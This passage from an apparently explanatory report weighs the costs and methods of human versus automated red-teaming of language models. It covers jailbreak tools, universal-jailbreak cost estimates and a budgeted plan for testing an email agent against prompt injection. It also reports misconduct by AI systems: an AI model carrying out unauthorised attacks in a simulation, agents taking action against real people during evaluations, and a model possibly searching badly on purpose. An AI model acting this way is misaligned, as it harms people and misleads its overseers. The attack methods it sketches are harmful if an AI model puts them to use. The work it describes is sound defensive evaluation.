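Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, about 58 times the 30 hours it took to develop the one successful attack.

A single finding also gives a very uncertain discovery rate. If the production version had been exactly as easy to break as the earlier classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

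### Prices of automated attacks

*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, compares three tools on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 18 HarmBench requests and the same final judge for each. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rework human-written jailbreak templates and tries each new template on every request. PAPILLON starts without templates and writes new ones for each request. AttnGCG is a variant of GCG, so it needs the target model's gradients.

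| Tool | Requests broken | Time | Fees for helper models | Fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | $0.47 | $0.03 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | $2.70 | $0.68 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | – | – |

These fees exclude the server that ran the target, which was the main expense for AttnGCG. They also exclude the work of writing GPTFuzzer's 25 starting templates. Since GPTFuzzer shares its templates across requests, its 15 successes may represent only a few strategies.

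The ranking of tools can change depending on whether effort is measured in steps or time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) penalises attacks for the number of steps they take, and penalises PAIR more heavily than GCG. But steps involve different amounts of computation. In the accounting of *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a PAIR step adds one pass through the attacker model, while a GCG step includes a gradient calculation and trials of 128 candidate suffixes. PAIR was much faster in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which used models from 2023. It took 34 seconds and about $0.03 per jailbreak, while GCG took 1.8 hours on an A100.

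Counting calls to helper models can also change how attacks rank on cost. TAP needed fewer queries to GPT-4 than PAIR did, but in one set of tests in *JailbreakSkill* (2026) it made about 45 calls per request to helper models, three times as many as PAIR. A commercial target model can still be the largest expense. *AMT-X* (2026) reports that its automated multi-turn attack cost $0.067 per attempt, with 31% going to the attacker model and the rest to the target.

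The most careful cost estimates come from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as explosives or hacking. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding just one this way would cost an attacker an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

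Their estimate multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per combination and the number of combinations tried before one works. It then corrects for near-duplicates. If *n* equally good jailbreaks have an average overlap *ρ* in the techniques they use, the correction multiplies the cost by

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*.

Ten jailbreaks with an average overlap of one half would therefore multiply the estimate by 5.5, because they would count as fewer than two distinct ones. The attacker also saves money by trying each combination on eight requests and running the full test of about 100 only on those that do well. This cut the cost of a jailbreak by a factor of five to eleven, compared with testing every combination in full.

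Human knowledge helped much more. Of the 500 combinations that the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5, a rate about 12 times that of random search. However, the price doesn't include the red-teamer's time. The choices also succeeded mostly in domains where random search had already done well, so they made known weaknesses cheaper to exploit but apparently didn't reveal new kinds.

For a domain where random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 to find, if one exists. This estimate applies only to their own toolkit, which excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies. It also depends on the judge, which missed 24% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the judge missed successes at random, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass.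 The misses can't be entirely random, because ten biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 passed. Still, the judge's errors may partly explain why nobody found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### An example with invented prices

Suppose a company tests one model in two ways. Ten experts work 40 hours each at $100 an hour and report 40 successes. A program costs $2,000 to set up and $2,000 to run, and it reports 1,000 successes. An expert then charges $50 for each reply checked. In the last column, software first sorts the program's successes into 30 groups for $500, and the expert checks three replies from each group.

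| | People | Program, every reply checked | Program, sorted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding successes | $40,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost per reported success | $1,000 | $4 | $4 |
| Sorting | – | – | $500 |
| Expert checks | $2,000 | $50,000 | $4,500 |
| Total | $42,000 | $54,000 | $9,000 |
| Distinct, confirmed findings | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Cost per distinct, confirmed finding | $2,100 | $3,857 | $643 |

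Per reported success, the program is 250 times cheaper than the people. If the expert checks every success, each of the program's findings costs nearly twice as much as one of the people's, because almost all the money is spent on reading variations of the same 14 strategies. Sorting the successes into groups first makes the program cheaper again, but the expert can then miss a rare strategy that was grouped with common ones. If the company lost four of the 14 findings that way, the other ten would cost $900 each, and nobody could tell from that price that any were missing.

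### How the balance is moving

Finding a flaw by hand takes much longer when developers have worked on safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AISI describes a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though AISI's testers still broke every system they tried. The rise isn't uniform across types of misuse. In AISI's tests, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. More capable models were barely harder to break, so hand testing won't become much slower simply because models improve.

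Automated attacks get cheaper as language models do. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Stronger safeguards offset some of this. Anvil needed about three times as many requests to extract reasoning from later versions of Anthropic's safeguards. If each request cost a thirteenth as much, the attack would still cost only about a quarter as much as before.

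An evaluator may not get the full saving. Both estimates hold performance constant, but a strong test may need the newest attacker model, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. Expert checking also doesn't get cheaper at the same rate, so better judges and better sorting would save far more than cheaper attacks. In the invented example, cutting the program's $2,000 running cost 13-fold would reduce the total by only about 3% if an expert still checked every reply.

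### The strain on human testers

Testing can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, whose repeated exposure to distressing material has documented effects on mental health. Red-teamers also help create the material. They may play a role in a disturbing conversation, push the model further, record how harmful the result was, and start again.

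*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how the work affects red-teamers psychologically, though it cites a study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. Its warnings about lasting symptoms, changed beliefs and substance abuse draw on other kinds of work that involve exposure to trauma. This evidence is too limited to estimate how many red-teamers suffer harm, but it is enough to justify precautions. A budget for human testing should therefore include psychological support and time away from the worst material.

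With automated testing, people don't have to write the attacks, but they may have more replies to read. In the invented example, an expert who checked every successful attack would read 1,000 harmful replies to the program's prompts and 40 to the human testers' prompts.

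## Choosing the mix for a robustness evaluation

Models keep improving as attackers and as targets, so the right mix of human and automated testing keeps changing. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to use the difference in ability between attacker and target to predict how the mix will change.

### The capability gap

The researchers tested 22 attackers on 29 targets, which gave more than 600 pairs. The attackers were open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Most models refuse to take part in red-teaming, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse. The targets kept their safety training and included closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

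Each attacker used four methods: PAIR, TAP, the multi-turn attack Crescendo, and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. It made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. A pair's ASR was the share of requests on which at least one attempt with its best method worked.

They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve:

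δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

logit(ASR) = *k*δ + *b*.

Here δ is the capability gap, and the median values across targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. An attacker with the same score as its target would therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models also fit the results for the closed reasoning models well. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training.

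The researchers forecast human attackers' success rates by assuming an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and applying the formula.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human success |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The last rows show that, near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points on a multiple-choice test changes the forecast a great deal.

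### How the forecast has fared

Unaided people seem to be finding it harder to jailbreak models. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls clever contestants in the company's first public contest, in September 2024, usually jailbreaking even the best-protected models within about a day. In 2026, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours on one of Anthropic's cyber tests without finding a universal jailbreak. The 2026 task was harder, so the two cases show only the direction of change.

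Better safeguards, rather than the models' general ability, seem to account for most of the difference. The UK's AISI found that more capable models were barely harder to break.

A comparison by Scale AI suggests the same. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test of six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. An open-weight model did worst, giving harmful help on 44% of prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. If ability alone explained the fall from 44% to 1%, the formula above would imply a gap as wide as that between MMLU-Pro scores of 50% and 93%. The leading open models of 2026 aren't nearly that far behind. The calculation is loose, because the formula describes adaptive attacks and Scale's prompts were fixed, but safety training and filters must explain a good deal of the difference.

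The forecast also assumes that a person's ability stays the same. But people now attack with AI tools, as the outside experts in Anthropic's cyber tests did, so their ability grows with every new release of those tools.

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how well it can attack. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and training made it the stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues had recognised that special training might make their predictions wrong, although the trained attackers of the time often did badly against newer targets.

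The forecast's direction is therefore useful, but its numbers are not. The forecast also supports using an attacker at least as capable as the target and retesting systems already in use when a much stronger open model appears.

### Matching the attack to the question

A static set of prompts is enough to check whether a new version has lost any of the old one's protection. The set should include legitimate requests, because otherwise a model can improve its score by refusing more. Oathout and colleagues write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

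A worst-case test before release requires automated adaptive search, and its result depends on which protections are active. Wallace and colleagues note that their tests on the contest replica left out OpenAI's system-level protections and so overstated what a real attacker would achieve. Testing the model without its filters is still worthwhile, since it shows how much robustness depends on them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* recommends testing early versions to discover unknown risks, but warns that later safeguards can make the findings obsolete.

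People are most useful when nobody has yet defined the failure, when judging a reply takes expertise, and when the automated judge needs checking. Human graders also need rules. At Scale, graders rate how harmful a request is before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent request look malicious. They also score whole conversations, since three partial answers can together provide a working tool. For coding agents, cyber experts judge whether the program the agent built is dangerous.

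### Combining human and automated attacks

A person's half-successful idea can be a good starting point for a search. Anthropic reports that testers from AISI and CAISI built a system that improved attacks step by step and turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. OpenAI has its testers write a small set of prompts and then uses a model to generate many more. GPT-Red also responds well to examples and general guidance about strategy.

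A search that starts from human suggestions may use its whole budget on prompts similar to them. An evaluator should therefore also run some searches without suggestions and report them separately, to show what the program can find alone.

Automated searches can also help people write prompts. When a search finds a prompt that works, a person can work out why. GPT-Red, for example, found that it could hijack models with text that imitated their own reasoning. Other researchers independently found the same kind of attack. OpenAI now tests for it as a category, and resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Someone who understands the weakness can look for other places where an agent might mistake outside text for its own, and write new scenarios for the next search.

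Understanding the cause also leads to better fixes. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to hide them from Anthropic's classifiers, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

### What developers, governments and contest organisers do

The large developers combine all these methods. Anthropic requires its ASL-3 safeguards for models that might help someone make dangerous weapons, and its report on them covers large-scale human red-teaming, automated evaluations, a bug bounty and a test of how well the company responds to new jailbreaks. Anthropic has since shifted towards automation. It set a goal of matching its bounty participants with an internal method, explaining that it might one day face state-sponsored teams more sophisticated than a bounty could simulate.

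OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and it still brings in human experts.

Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI access to prototypes, unprotected models, classifier scores, descriptions of how its safeguards work and lists of the specific requests it prohibits. But such access can depend on politics. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House asked both companies in September not to share their latest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A developer that relies on a single institute for independent testing may have to release a model without that testing.

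AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which other language models simulated the entire environment. Astra had only been told to complete the evaluation, but with its cyber classifiers off, it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. Tests with adversarial prompts need to be accompanied by tests like this one, because a model that resists every attack can still misbehave when no one is attacking it.

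Testing capable agents also carries risks. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after agents with internet access took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation work could resume by October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. A realistic budget for automated testing has to include these safeguards.

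Public contests are getting larger and more technical. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Gray Swan planned new scenarios every week until 2 November. It also runs private contests for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements, sometimes on models without safeguards.

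### What no successes can show

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1%, which is still high if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

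The bound can also easily come out too low. If the 300 attempts are 30 ideas with ten rewordings each, *n* is closer to 30 and the bound is closer to 10%. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, a bound of 1% becomes about 1.3%.

The bound does not hold against an adaptive attacker, because it applies only to further attempts drawn in the same way as the first 300, and an adaptive attacker changes how it chooses attempts. If one strategy in a thousand works every time and the rest never do, a tester who tries 300 strategies at random has a 74% chance of finding nothing. That tester would correctly report that random attempts succeed less than 1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the working strategy can succeed every time. Feedback from near misses may help the attacker find it long before the thousandth try.

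An evaluator can make a narrower claim by counting whole searches instead of single prompts. If 20 independent searches of 200 queries each find no successful prompt, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such search would succeed is about 14%. The bound accounts for the attacker adapting within each search, but it applies only to that attacker with that budget, and running more searches would not extend it to a better attacker.

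### A plan for $100,000

For example, a company about to release an agent that reads email and edits files might have $100,000 to test whether planted instructions can hijack it. At invented prices, people cost $100 an hour and an automatic search of up to 200 queries costs $50. The company writes 80 scenarios, uses 40 for testing and locks the other 40 away.

| Stage | Cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
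| Write the scenarios and scoring rules | $8,000 | When two graders agree on nearly all of a set of sample replies |
| Replay old attacks and ordinary tasks | $2,000 | At the end of the list, after fixing any old attack that works again |
| People explore freely | $25,000 | After 250 hours, or after 50 hours in a row without a new kind of failure |
| Automated search | $30,000 | In each scenario, after three different confirmed strategies or the last planned search |
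| People attack scenarios that survived the search | $15,000 | After 150 hours |
| Experts check the results | $12,000 | After reading examples from every group of successes and a random sample of claimed failures |
| Fix the flaws, then test with a new attacker | $8,000 | After four searches in each locked-away scenario |

People explore before the search so that their discoveries can guide it. Two-thirds of the search budget goes to ten independent searches in each of the 40 scenarios, without human suggestions. The rest goes to 200 searches that start from what people found. Several short searches are better than one long one, because the search in the 2025 study of twelve defences usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

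The judge that guides the search can be cheap. When Panfilov and colleagues swapped the judge inside PAIR and scored all 25 prompts with a separate judge, the success rate barely changed. A better judge helped only in picking the single best prompt. The company can therefore use its expensive judge only for the final scoring.

People then focus on the scenarios that the search couldn't break, and can consult its most promising failed attempts. Any money saved by early stopping should go to this stage, because each success here reveals something the search missed.

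The attacker in the last stage should use a different model from the main search, and nobody should have trained or adjusted the agent on its attacks. It should attack the locked-away scenarios, because the company has just repaired the agent using the other 40. If it breaks the agent in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 7% in similar scenarios, with four searches per scenario. If it succeeds in any, the company will want to train the agent on those attacks and will then need a new attacker for the next test.

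If every search in this plan runs to its limit, the programs send 152,000 prompts. People, working at 20 prompts an hour, send 8,000, or 5% of the total. Yet 60% of the money pays for people, including those who write the rules and check the results. A company that describes its testing as "95% automated" may therefore still spend most of its testing budget on human work.

### What to report

Readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing how the testers obtained it. This table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for the plan above.

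| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Release version, with all filters on |
| Access | Attackers could edit one email or file and see the agent's actions, but not its weights or filter scores |
| Budget | Ten searches per scenario, up to 200 queries each, and 400 hours of human testing |
| Pool size | Eight people, of whom six tried every surviving scenario, and two attacker models |
| Unit of success | Scenarios with at least one confirmed success in ten searches |
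| Judge error | Passed 6% of failed attacks and missed 14% of successful ones, in a sample read by hand |
| Duplicates | 212 confirmed successes, using 17 strategies |
| Use in training | The agent never trained on attacks from the final attacker |

The report should also give the stopping rules, because they can distort the success rate. If a search stops at its first success, on attempt *N*, the evaluator might record a success rate of 1/*N* for that scenario. When each attempt has a 10% chance of success, these recorded rates average about 26%, because early successes count too heavily. Dividing all successes by all attempts avoids most of this error when there are many scenarios.

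For jailbreaks, readers also need to know how much the attack helped the attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful text appears and rarely measuring what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. It would help to compare the jailbroken reply with the model's reply to the plain request and with what someone could get without the model.

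### How much to leave to people

Mostly automated testing is practical because it is fast and easy to repeat. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks can't hold a contest for each one, but it can run the same search every time. Skilled people are also becoming harder to find. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack agents, because it takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. The Arena's community of about 15,000 hasn't shrunk, but he thinks it would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan.

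If the capability gap keeps widening, an unaided person will contribute less per hour, which is why Panfilov and colleagues expect automated red-teaming to become the key tool.

Relying on a model to search for adversarial prompts carries two risks. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so the attacker may overlook weaknesses it shares with its target. A capable model might also deliberately search badly, and an evaluator could mistake its failure for robustness in the target. An evaluator can check for both problems by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the attacker finds. People need to choose these flaws, and should include some that no previous search has found.

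Having people write a large share of the adversarial prompts also keeps them practised at it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company hiring by technical background would probably have missed. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Developers that stopped paying for human testing might struggle to find skilled testers later, when they needed someone to investigate why an evaluation had found suspiciously few weaknesses.

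The case for automation is now very strong for attacks on scenarios that someone has already defined, but much weaker for deciding which scenarios to test and whether the results are right. A company can decide how much of the attacking people should do by dividing the cost of their attacks by the number of distinct, confirmed failures that only they found in its own evaluations. If people find nothing new in several evaluations in a row, the company can cut the hours they spend attacking. It should still pay them to check the judge and plant the flaws, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the automated attacker had stopped working.
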